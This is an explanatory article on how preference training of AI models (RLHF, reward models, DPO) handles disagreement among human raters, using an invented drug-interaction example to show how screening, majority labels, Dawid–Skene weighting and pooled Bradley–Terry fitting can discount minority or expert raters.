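# Whether preference-trained AI models discount dissenting evaluators

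## How preference training works and what it means to discount a rater

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. The model then tends to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including mistakes and abuse. Most AI assistants therefore go through a further stage called preference training. People read two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is appealing because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

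Raters, also called annotators, labelers or evaluators, compare the model's responses. They often disagree, and a developer who wants a single assistant has to resolve their disagreements. A rater who is overruled may have been careless, have unusual tastes, or know something the others do not.

### From comparisons to a finished assistant

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and much-cited example of the method. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

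Contractors cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the team trained a stand-in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score. What connects scores to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

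where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, since adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

L = −Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

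summed over all the comparisons. A comparison adds a lot to the loss when the model has given the rejected answer the higher score.

In an invented example, a patient asks an assistant whether he can take a new tablet alongside his usual medicine. Answer A confidently reassures him, while answer B warns that the two drugs interact. Of ten raters, eight lay raters choose A and two pharmacists choose B. If the reward model can set the gap between the two scores freely, the loss is −8 log σ(d) − 2 log σ(−d), where d is A's lead over B. The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, which puts A ahead by log 4, or about 1.39 points. The pharmacists' votes narrow A's lead, but A still ranks first.

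Ten votes on one pair is unusual. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor. In a dataset like that, the eight-to-two split would be spread across many similar questions with one vote each, and nobody looking at a single question would see any dissent.

In the next stage, policy training, the language model (now called the policy) produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation for InstructGPT) shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally a copy of the language model from just before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. No rater takes part in this stage, so the ten people in the drug case affect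 the policy only through the gap of 1.39 between two scores. The effect of that gap depends on the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap can move a large amount of probability from one answer to the other, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best policy under the penalised objective has an exact formula in terms of the scores and the reference model. They turned the formula round. An answer's score then equals β · log(π/ρ), where π is the probability that the policy gives the answer, ρ is the probability under the reference model, and β is the strength of the penalty. There is also a term that depends on the prompt alone, but it is the same for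 both answers and cancels in any comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives, for each comparison,

−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)] )

which the developer can minimise directly on the language model. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is simpler to run, though it still assumes, as Liu and colleagues observe, that one scale of quality lies behind everybody's choices. The eight votes and the two votes enter the DPO loss just as they entered the reward model's.

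### Who voted is not in the data

Rafailov and colleagues define the dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The drug case would supply ten triples, eight with A preferred and two with B, and nothing would mark those two as the work of pharmacists. This is pooled training, the normal arrangement. In *PEBS*, a paper on correcting for differences between raters, Raj (2026) describes the usual loss as dropping the index identifying which rater gave each judgement. The fitted model then describes an average rater who need not resemble any actual one. Halpern and colleagues say the method assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a common truth.

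The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result implying that a reward model cannot infer from pairwise choices alone that two kinds of people voted. When raters differ in hidden ways, those choices do not determine the mix of types, and identifying it requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's contractors produced longer rankings, but the training loss split them into pairs.

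A pooled reward model doesn't track who gave each rating, so it can't learn how reliable the pharmacists are. This matters for the word "discount", which can mean at least three different things.

### Three senses of discounting

**Under-counting** means that minority votes affect the outcome less than their share would warrant. In the drug case, B has 20% of the votes. If the developer replaces the ten votes with a majority label, the most common choice, B's share of the training data falls to zero. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems do this. Under-counting can also happen later, for instance if the finished assistant gives the reassuring answer 99 times in 100.

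**Down-weighting** a rater means giving that rater less weight because they disagree with others. One common method, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives each rater a reliability number k, so that the chance of choosing A becomes σ(k · (r(A) − r(B))). A rater with a high k nearly always picks the answer with the higher score, while one with k near zero picks almost at random, so their choices provide almost no information about the scores. A developer could set k from credentials, which would give the pharmacists more influence. But if the developer estimates k from how well a rater's choices fit scores learned mostly from lay raters, the pharmacists would have less influence and would look much like people clicking at random.

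**Learned distrust** is a finished assistant's tendency to treat the people it deals with as less credible when they dissent. Suppose a user writes that three colleagues think the two drugs are safe together but a fourth disagrees, and includes the fourth colleague's reason. An assistant with learned distrust would treat that reason as less credible than if someone in the majority had given it with equally good support.

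None of these implies another. A majority label under-counts the pharmacists even though every rater had one full vote and the developer may think highly of both. Down-weighting can increase the minority's share of the vote on a given question. If one of the eight lay raters has often differed from her colleagues on other questions, a reliability procedure might halve her weight. A would then have 7.5 votes to B's 2, and B's share would rise from 20% to 21%.

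Vote counts and rater weights affect the training loss, but they don't necessarily produce learned distrust. The resulting model may favour answer A and still give way at once when a user says she is a pharmacist and explains the interaction. Conversely, if all ten raters preferred answers that side with a group against its lone objector, training on their votes would push the model towards learned distrust, even though no rater was outvoted or given less weight. Finding out whether real assistants have learned this distrust requires experiments on those assistants, because evidence about vote counts can't show it.

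### Error, taste and knowledge

Liu and colleagues list expertise, attention, values and consistency among the ways raters differ. Any of these can put someone in the minority. One person might choose B because she misread the question, another because he dislikes breezy reassurance from a machine, though he knows nothing about either drug, and the pharmacist because A is dangerous. The three choices look identical in the dataset, but a sensible developer would want to discard the first, balance the second against other people's tastes, and let the pharmacist's override the rest.

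These categories can also overlap. Pharmacists may be more cautious than their patients would wish, so a pharmacist's vote for B may reflect both knowledge and values. Reliability also varies by subject. Someone who is reliable on drug interactions may be no better than anyone else at judging poetry, and a single reliability number per rater cannot represent that difference.

Rafailov and colleagues raise a closely related worry at the start of their paper. A developer may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but certainly does not want the model to repeat it in half of its answers. Preference training is supposed to select the better part of what the model has absorbed, and it works as long as raters can recognise that part. In the drug case, most raters share the misconception, so their comparisons select for it.

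As a precaution, OpenAI generally told contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, according to Ouyang and colleagues. This should help with a question about Portuguese tax law, but it helps less with one about two common tablets, because a lay rater has no reason to suspect that expertise is needed.

### What a rater is there to supply

Whether discounting a rater is a fault depends on why the developer consulted raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have. Under **extension**, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under **evidence**, they provide independent grounds for beliefs about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under **authority**, they have some right to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the wider population. Each role leads to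 different advice on how to run the annotation process.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their work | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers | A single verdict usually suffices |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Agreement between raters | A single verdict usually suffices |
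| Evidence about preferences | A representative pool, or good judges of public opinion | Neither of these checks | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of these checks | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

If the raters are extending the designers' views, the designers may overrule any of them. If the designers want short, calming answers, the two votes for B don't reflect that aim, and discarding them wrongs nobody. The patient is still in danger, but the blame lies with what the designers wanted. Coyne also allows that the designers may want answers to be true. In that case, raters should be chosen for their grasp of the truth, and the case becomes one about evidence.

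The ratings in the drug case are naturally read as evidence about facts, and Coyne uses a similar example, whether advice on medication dosage is correct. On this reading, the first mistake was recruiting eight people who lacked the relevant knowledge. Coyne thinks a single verdict can be defensible for factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, the majority of a large group is very probably right if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If lay raters are more likely than not to fall for a confident tone, the second condition fails, and adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

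Even when the condition holds, a headcount is a poor summary of the evidence. Suppose each lay rater picks the medically better answer 55% of the time and each pharmacist 95% of the time, all independently. Starting from even odds, the eight lay votes for A favour it by about 5 to 1, while the two pharmacist votes for B favour it by 361 to 1, so the ten votes together support B by roughly 72 to 1. A procedure that gave every vote its exact share would still choose A, which is probably the worse answer, even though it involved no under-counting or down-weighting.

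Whether it is fair to outvote a rater also depends on whether the group has the authority to decide. In a legislature, experts get no extra votes, and an eight-to-two defeat can be fair, particularly if the losers have other chances to win. A group that loses on every question has a stronger complaint. But ten contractors hired for convenience don't have a legislature's authority. On Coyne's account, they could have it only if they were a random or representative sample and the developer accepted their decisions as binding.

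Developers seldom say which role they intend raters to play. Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and classes Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence, because raters could interpret those two words for themselves. But InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of helpfulness they should apply. With an instruction like that, the eight lay raters and the two pharmacists may have split because they were answering different questions, the lay raters judging which answer would comfort a worried patient and the pharmacists judging which was correct.

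Coyne proposes asking each question separately, with its own raters and rules. A could then win on tone by eight votes to two, and B could win on accuracy with only the pharmacists voting. Coyne concedes that somebody would still have to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy, but replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, whether or not its designers chose it.

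## How rater screening, majority votes and reliability scores remove dissent before training

A reward model learns only from the comparisons it is trained on, and developers usually clean these first. They choose which raters to hire, discard some items, merge several votes into one label and sometimes give certain raters more weight than others. They do this because some raters are careless and a few click at random to finish sooner. But developers without an answer key usually treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness, so they can also remove people who disagree for better reasons.

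### Hiring for agreement

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's contractors before hiring them. According to Ouyang and colleagues, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff on both tasks. They also graded each candidate's written answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The following year, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described a similar procedure at Meta in *Llama 2*, with four tests for raters. One test had 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and candidates passed if they matched the team on more than 26.

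Rejecting a candidate is the most complete form of down-weighting, because it gives their answers zero weight on every question. Which candidates fail depends on what the test covers. Suppose a pharmacist takes a test of 100 questions, ten of them about medicines, and contradicts the developer on six of those ten. If she matches the developer on 80 of the other 90, she scores 84% and passes. On a test with only medicine questions, she would score 40% and fail. A general test therefore tends to pass people who disagree with the developer mainly in a narrow area of expertise, and is more likely to reject people whose values or tastes differ from the developer's across many subjects.

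OpenAI screened the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data. It also hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, to check whether the finished model pleased people who had not supplied that data. These raters agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. Screening had not obviously made the contractors more alike, though these figures don't measure how often either group agreed with the researchers.

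Coyne classes InstructGPT's raters as extending the designers' views. For that role, screening for agreement selects people who can do the job. When raters are meant to provide evidence about facts, the screening test works only where the developer's own labels are right. For example, a developer who shares the lay misconception about the two tablets will fail pharmacists who correct it.

### Discarding disputed items

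When several people rate the same answer, the developer can see where they disagree and can discard the answers in dispute. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did this for *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They collected at least three ratings for each answer, requested more when the first ones differed widely, and left out answers on which the raters still disagreed widely.

Keeping only the questions on which all raters agree can reduce a minority's share of the training labels far below its share of the rater pool. For example, a large pool might be 20% pharmacists, all of whom prefer the cautious answer to a set of questions, while everyone else prefers the reassuring one. If the developer assigns three raters at random to each question, all three will be lay raters 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three will be pharmacists 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The developer discards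 the other 48% of the questions, and raters prefer the cautious answer on 1.5% of those that remain.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 67.9% of the posts whose final label was offensive, but on only 35.5% of the normal ones. A unanimity rule would discard about two thirds of the offensive posts and one third of the normal ones, leaving few examples of the category that people find hardest to define.

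Filtering out disputed questions helps dissenters in one way, because it removes the majority's votes along with theirs, so the reward model doesn't learn to favour the reassuring answer directly from those questions. But the model still has to score such answers later, and it will generalise from easier questions, where confident-sounding answers may have tended to be correct.

### Taking the majority vote

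A developer who keeps the disputed items usually replaces the votes on each with a majority label. In the same pool, the pharmacists' answer becomes the label only if at least two of the three raters are pharmacists. The chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so a group with 20% of the raters decides 10.4% of the questions on which the two groups differ. Collecting more votes makes the gap wider. With five raters per question the figure falls to 5.8%, and with seven to 3.3%. A single rater per question, the cheap arrangement that OpenAI used for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, would give the pharmacists 20% of the labels on average. Paying for extra votes, a standard way to improve quality, therefore increases under-counting whenever the developer goes on to keep only the winner.

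Majority labels also omit how close the vote was, so a five-to-nothing vote and a three-to-two vote produce the same training example. Muhumuza and colleagues measured one consequence by training three classifiers on HateXplain, all built from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from soft labels, which keep the proportions of the vote, such as 67% and 33% for a two-to-one split. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these to get its prediction.

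| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong at the hate/offensive boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

The last column covers posts that every rater considered harmful but on which they disagreed about whether the harm amounted to hate. When the classifier trained on majority labels got these posts wrong, its confidence averaged 71%. Its training data contained no record that a third of the raters had disagreed with the majority. Keeping the raters separate lowered confidence to about 50%, but it also lowered accuracy on disputed posts. Accuracy on disputed posts with a majority label of "offensive" fell from 45.4% to 24.5%.

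These accuracy figures call for caution because the reference label for a disputed post comes from a two-to-one vote, so some of the supposed errors must match the third worker's choice. Averaging the 106 outputs also reintroduces something like a majority vote at the last step, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. The confidence result is less affected by these problems, since 71% is too high for an answer that at most one of three people gave.

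HateXplain offers some evidence that the dissenting workers weren't simply inattentive. Workers highlighted the words that had led them to their label. At the hate/offensive boundary, 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They had apparently read the post with equal care but applied different thresholds for hate speech. With three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, the study can't establish why their thresholds differed. It also concerns classifiers, and Muhumuza and colleagues leave its extension to reward models as a hypothesis for others to test.

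### Estimating reliability from agreement

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) points out that majority voting gives a diligent worker and a spammer the same influence. The classic remedy is an algorithm that the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and the raters' accuracies together, without an answer key. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "a popularity contest for labels" that measures agreement between peers.

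In the simplest version, each item has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each rater has a single accuracy a, the chance of choosing correctly. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Take the majority answer on every item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of that rater's votes that match the current guesses.
3. Work out the answers again by a weighted vote in which each rater has the weight log(a/(1−a)).
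4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

The standard version uses probabilities instead of firm guesses, so a vote on an item whose label is uncertain counts only partly for or against a rater. Each round raises the probability of the recorded votes under the model or leaves it unchanged, and the rounds repeat until the estimates settle.

The weight in step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. A rater with accuracy a votes for A with probability a if A is correct and 1−a if B is, so a vote for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by a/(1−a). When raters err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms, which are the weights, add. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of 0, one who is right 90% of the time has 2.20, and one who is right 99% of the time has 4.60. The earlier calculation in which two pharmacists outweighed eight lay raters used the same factors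 but started from known accuracies. Dawid–Skene has to estimate them, and in the first round it can do so only from each rater's agreement with the majority.

Suppose the eight lay raters and two pharmacists each judge 100 pairs of answers about medicines. The lay raters always agree with one another. The pharmacists agree with them on 80 pairs and both correctly dissent on the other 20. The majority vote matches the lay raters' answer on every pair, so step 2 puts their accuracy at 100% and the pharmacists' at 80%. An accuracy of 100% would give an infinite weight, so software normally lowers it slightly, here to 99%. Each lay rater then has a weight of 4.60 and each pharmacist 1.39, so the pharmacists, who are 20% of the raters, have 7% of the total weight.

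On each disputed item, the computed odds on the lay answer come to more than 500 trillion to one. No label changes, so the algorithm stops. The pharmacists' position gets worse the more often they correct the others:

| Items on which both pharmacists dissent | Their estimated accuracy | Weight of each pharmacist | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 14% |
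| 20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 7% |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 0.40 | −0.41 | Counts in reverse |

At 60 dissents the weight is negative, so a pharmacist's vote for B raises the computed odds on A. Changing the smoothing changes the exact shares (with lay raters at 0.95, the 7% becomes about 11%) but not the direction of the effect.

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when a particular label is correct. This helps with raters who lean one way, but it can discount the pharmacists' dissent even more heavily. Suppose the lay raters chose reassurance on 50 of the 100 items and caution on the other 50, and all 20 dissents were votes for caution against reassurance. The algorithm then estimates that the pharmacists vote for caution 40% of the time when reassurance is correct and, after smoothing, 99%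 of the time when caution is correct. The weight of a pharmacist's vote for caution falls from 1.39 to log(0.99/0.40), or 0.91. The weight of a vote for reassurance rises to log(0.60/0.01), or 4.09, because the pharmacists almost never choose it against the majority.

### Why a shared mistake defeats the method

Dawid–Skene assumes that every item has one true answer and that, given this answer, the raters make their mistakes independently. The lay raters in the example violate the second assumption because they share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 20 items.

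If the raters' errors really were independent, the majority's verdict would be the sensible one. For the pharmacists to be right, all eight lay raters, each 80% accurate, must have erred together on 20 items, when the chance of this is 0.2⁸, or about 2.6 in a million, per item. For the lay raters to be right, only the two pharmacists must have erred together, which has a 4% chance per item. The algorithm applies the independence assumption correctly but gets the wrong answer because the assumption is false, so a better starting guess may not help. Suppose it starts by taking the pharmacists' verdicts as the truth, with the same smoothing. The two pharmacists then have a combined weight of 9.2, but the eight lay raters, at 80% accuracy each, have 11.1, so the disputed items revert to the lay answer.

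The assumption also fails when raters disagree about values. If 20% of raters dislike breezy reassurance and the rest enjoy it, neither group is inaccurate, but the algorithm will still estimate a low accuracy for the smaller one. Braylan and colleagues advise against aggregating labels when many different answers are equally valid. They also warn that combining labels might amplify a systematic bias that raters share. They note that earlier researchers considered it essential in such cases to have some items with known answers, so that a rater's weight doesn't depend only on agreement with other raters.

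### Where reliability weighting helps

Combining raters' votes improves labels greatly when the majority is mostly right and errors are scattered. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated raters labelling product names from shop receipts, for example by judging whether an item is granulated sugar. Of the 12 raters, five were right 85–97% of the time, five were right 58–72% of the time, and two were wrong at least half the time. With five votes per item, majority voting recovered 87.3% of the correct labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. With seven votes, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%.

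The better labels also improved the study's strongest classifier, which reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.988 when trained on the five-vote Dawid–Skene labels and 0.970 with majority labels. Braylan and colleagues cite several benchmark studies on real data that found Dawid–Skene among the best methods across datasets. A developer who weighted all raters equally would let random clickers outvote careful raters, including experts.

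Beskorovainyi also tested a cruder rule, which a working price-coding system had used. Every rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for each vote that agrees with the consensus and loses 0.1 for each that doesn't, within limits of 0 and 2. The rule has little effect, because anyone who agrees more than half the time drifts up to the upper limit. With five votes it recovered 88.1% of the labels, less than a percentage point better than majority voting. Pharmacists who dissented on 20 of 100 items would normally end close to the maximum weight. The rule therefore does little harm to good raters who are sometimes outvoted, though it is also poor at detecting bad ones.

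The simulation drew every vote independently, as Dawid–Skene requires, so it could not show what happens when many raters share a misconception. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, found that simulations with evenly spread errors can be too optimistic. They collected 2,680 labels from 67 people to see which kinds of image people confuse. Their labelling system, which builds on Dawid–Skene, performed noticeably worse with simulated workers who made these mistakes than with workers whose errors were evenly spread.

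### Recent methods for language models

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies the same idea to preference training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), applies the full Dawid–Skene model to comparisons in which raters can prefer the first answer, prefer the second, or call a tie. A rater's reliability is the average of the three accuracies in that rater's confusion matrix. RGPO finds the most probable label for each comparison, drops the comparisons where that label is a tie, and trains the language model on the rest with a version of DPO.

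RGPO then adjusts how strongly each comparison counts. It adds up the reliability scores on either side of the dispute, converts them into shares and calculates the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The comparison's weight in the loss is

½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. With reliabilities of 0.99 for the lay raters and 0.80 for the pharmacists, the pharmacists' share on a disputed item is 17%. If λ is 1, the item has a weight of 0.67, against 0.88 for a unanimous one. The model still learns to prefer the reassuring answer, but with about three quarters of the usual force. This is gentler on dissenters than an ordinary majority label, which would count in full, and harsher than leaving all ten votes in the data, since the two votes for caution disappear.

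Huang and colleagues' central assumption, which they state openly, is that each comparison has a latent true preference. They present this preference as a statistical summary and don't insist that one answer is objectively correct. In a summary for general readers, they also accept that people may disagree because they have different standards. But the method cannot separate such people from unreliable raters, because it uses only the pattern of votes. RGPO outperformed standard baselines on alignment benchmarks, but a model's average score could improve even if it got every item wrong on which a few well-informed raters were right.

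A second ICML paper, *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), applies reliability weighting to AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. Its method, BT-sigma, gives each judge the reliability number k described earlier, written as a divisor c = 1/k. A judge with a large c picks between answers almost at random. The method estimates the scores and every judge's c together, using only the comparisons.

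Qian and colleagues report that BT-sigma came closer to human judgements than simple averaging did on benchmarks for summaries and other generated text. The estimated values of c also tracked a separate check on each judge, which measured how often it preferred X to Y, Y to Z and then Z to X. Such cycles are a sign of real unreliability, so for these judges the weights appear to measure more than agreement with the other judges. But the formula doesn't protect a judge with a coherent minority view. A judge that consistently ranked answers in the opposite order from the others would produce no cycles, yet the best-fitting value of c would be extremely large, so BT-sigma would treat its choices as noise.

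Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues did build a test in which the reliable rater is outnumbered. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model on labels from several raters while estimating an expertise value β for each of them. For a question with K possible answers, the method assumes that

P(rater gives answer y) = β · P(model gives answer y) + (1 − β)/K

so a rater with β = 1 always answers as the model would, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. The model and the expertise values adjust to each other during training. This is supervised training on questions with fixed answers, and Ghiasvand and colleagues have not extended it to open-ended text.

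In their hardest setting, one simulated rater is right 90% of the time and two others only 10% of the time. All three label every question. The table gives the resulting accuracy of a mid-sized model on two of the five question sets, OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, and PIQA, which has two:

| Method | OpenBookQA (four options) | PIQA (two options) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all labels as they are | 44.9% | 48.1% |
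| Majority vote, then train | 43.0% | 39.3% |
| Dawid–Skene, then train | 19.4% | 35.1% |
| REALM | 56.6% | 64.8% |

Dawid–Skene did worse than using the raw labels, here and on the other three question sets. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable majority, which pulls Dawid–Skene's estimates towards the wrong consensus. REALM did best on all five.

PIQA is the closest of these to the drug case because it has only two options, so raters who are both wrong must agree. The two bad raters give the same wrong answer on 81% of the questions, and the majority vote is right on only about 17%. On OpenBookQA, their mistakes are spread over three wrong options, so they give the same wrong answer only 27% of the time and outvote the good rater less often.

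REALM succeeded on PIQA even though the votes favour the two bad raters, most likely because the language model could already answer many of the questions. Even after training on majority labels, about 83% of which were wrong, it answered 39% of the questions correctly. The reliable rater would therefore have agreed with the model from the start, and REALM could identify that rater before the others' labels made the model less accurate. In a related experiment with one label per question, accuracy on PIQA was 65.7% when the expertise values adjusted quickly and 40.9% when they adjusted slowly, because the slower adjustment gave the model time to absorb the bad labels.

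If that explanation is right, REALM assesses raters by their agreement with what the model learned before preference training instead of their agreement with other raters. That would help a pharmacist whose warning also appears in textbooks in the model's training data, but it would do little for one who knows about a drug interaction that is missing from that data or that most of it describes incorrectly.

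The test also had only one good rater, who was better than the others on every question, whereas the pharmacists' advantage is limited to some subjects. Ghiasvand and colleagues partly addressed this by combining three question sets, making each rater reliable on only one of them, and estimating a separate β for every rater on every set. With REALM, their largest model scored 61.4%, against 54.9% with raw labels, even though each expert was outnumbered two to one in their own subject. However, the developer had to specify in advance which subject each question belonged to.

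## What a pooled reward model does with minority votes

Data cleaning determines which votes reach the reward model, and fitting turns those votes into scores. The same ten ratings can produce very different scores depending on whether the developer kept all ten or only the option with the most votes.

### The size of the gap

When the data include all ten votes on the drug question, the reward model scores the reassuring answer A 1.39 points above the warning B, a gap that preserves the eight-to-two split exactly. A developer can get the same gap by storing one comparison with a soft label of 0.8, because its loss, −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), is the ten-vote loss divided by ten.

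If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss becomes −log σ(d), which has no minimum. It falls from 0.22 when A leads by 1.39 points to 0.05 at 3 points and 0.007 at 5. In theory A's lead would grow without limit, but in practice it stops because developers end training early or penalise large scores, and because the same network has to fit many other comparisons. None of these limits depends on how the pharmacists voted, so a ten-to-nothing vote would have produced the same lead.

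Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found this difference in trained models, where soft labels gave smaller score gaps than majority labels. One of their datasets was MultiPref, a public collection with four raters per comparison. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the version trained on MultiPref's majority labels was right 75.9% of the time, against 71.7% for the soft-label version. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the soft-label version was right more often, 59.3% against 57.1%, and its probabilities were much better. Its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.236, against 0.295 for the majority-label version. The majority-label version was so overconfident that it scored worse than a model that predicted 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

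A small gap between two answers' scores is still ambiguous. A gap of 1.39 could equally mean that eight raters firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B, or that all ten lean towards A and each would pick B one time in five. Fang and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as absorbing disagreement by shrinking this gap. Some newer reward models give each answer a spread as well as a score to tell these cases apart.

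Neither version of the data records how strong each rater's preference was. The pharmacists may think answer A could kill someone, while the lay raters may have found it slightly warmer in tone. The votes would be the same if the pharmacists' preference were mild and the lay raters' were strong. MultiPref's raters did mark whether the better answer was slightly or significantly better, but the standard loss uses only which answer won.

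### The voting rule inside the loss

A pooled reward model gives the higher score to whichever of two answers has more votes. With three or more answers, the scores have to fit several comparisons at once, so an answer can get the highest score even though most raters prefer another one.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity. They proved that, with hidden context, pooled Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes a fixed list of answers, unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

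The reason lies in the condition for the best fit. At that point, moving a single score slightly up or down cannot reduce the loss. Leaving aside the small penalty on large scores that the proof includes, this means that for every answer a,

Σ P(a rater prefers a to b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b))

where both sums run over all the other answers b. The wins that the model predicts for an answer must add up to the wins it actually received, so an answer with more wins in total needs a higher score. But the prediction for any single pair can be wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

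Suppose the drug question has a third answer, C, which refuses to discuss medicines. In a larger pool, 60% of raters rank the reassurance A first, the warning B second and the refusal C last. The other 40% think false reassurance is the worst outcome, so they rank B first, C second and A last. Solving the equations gives scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
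|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The average win rates are 0.6 for A (the reassurance), 0.7 for B (the warning) and 0.2 for C. The model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. It predicts that 58% would choose B over A, when only 40% would. B scores higher because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. The minority gets its first choice, so pooled fitting doesn't always under-count minority votes.

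This advantage depends on C being in the comparison. Without it, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score. The outcome therefore depends partly on which answers the language model produced for rating, which raters don't control. The majority could also change the outcome by misreporting its views. If the 60% falsely ranked B below the refusal (C), the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

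Borda counting can also push down an answer that some people value highly. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options from 0.8 upwards, half the raters gave twice the number and half gave zero, so the average value still rose with the number. But the average win rate fell from about 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 at 0.8, and reached only 0.55 at the top. The learned scores closely followed the win rates, so the options with the highest average value scored below many that everyone found fairly good.

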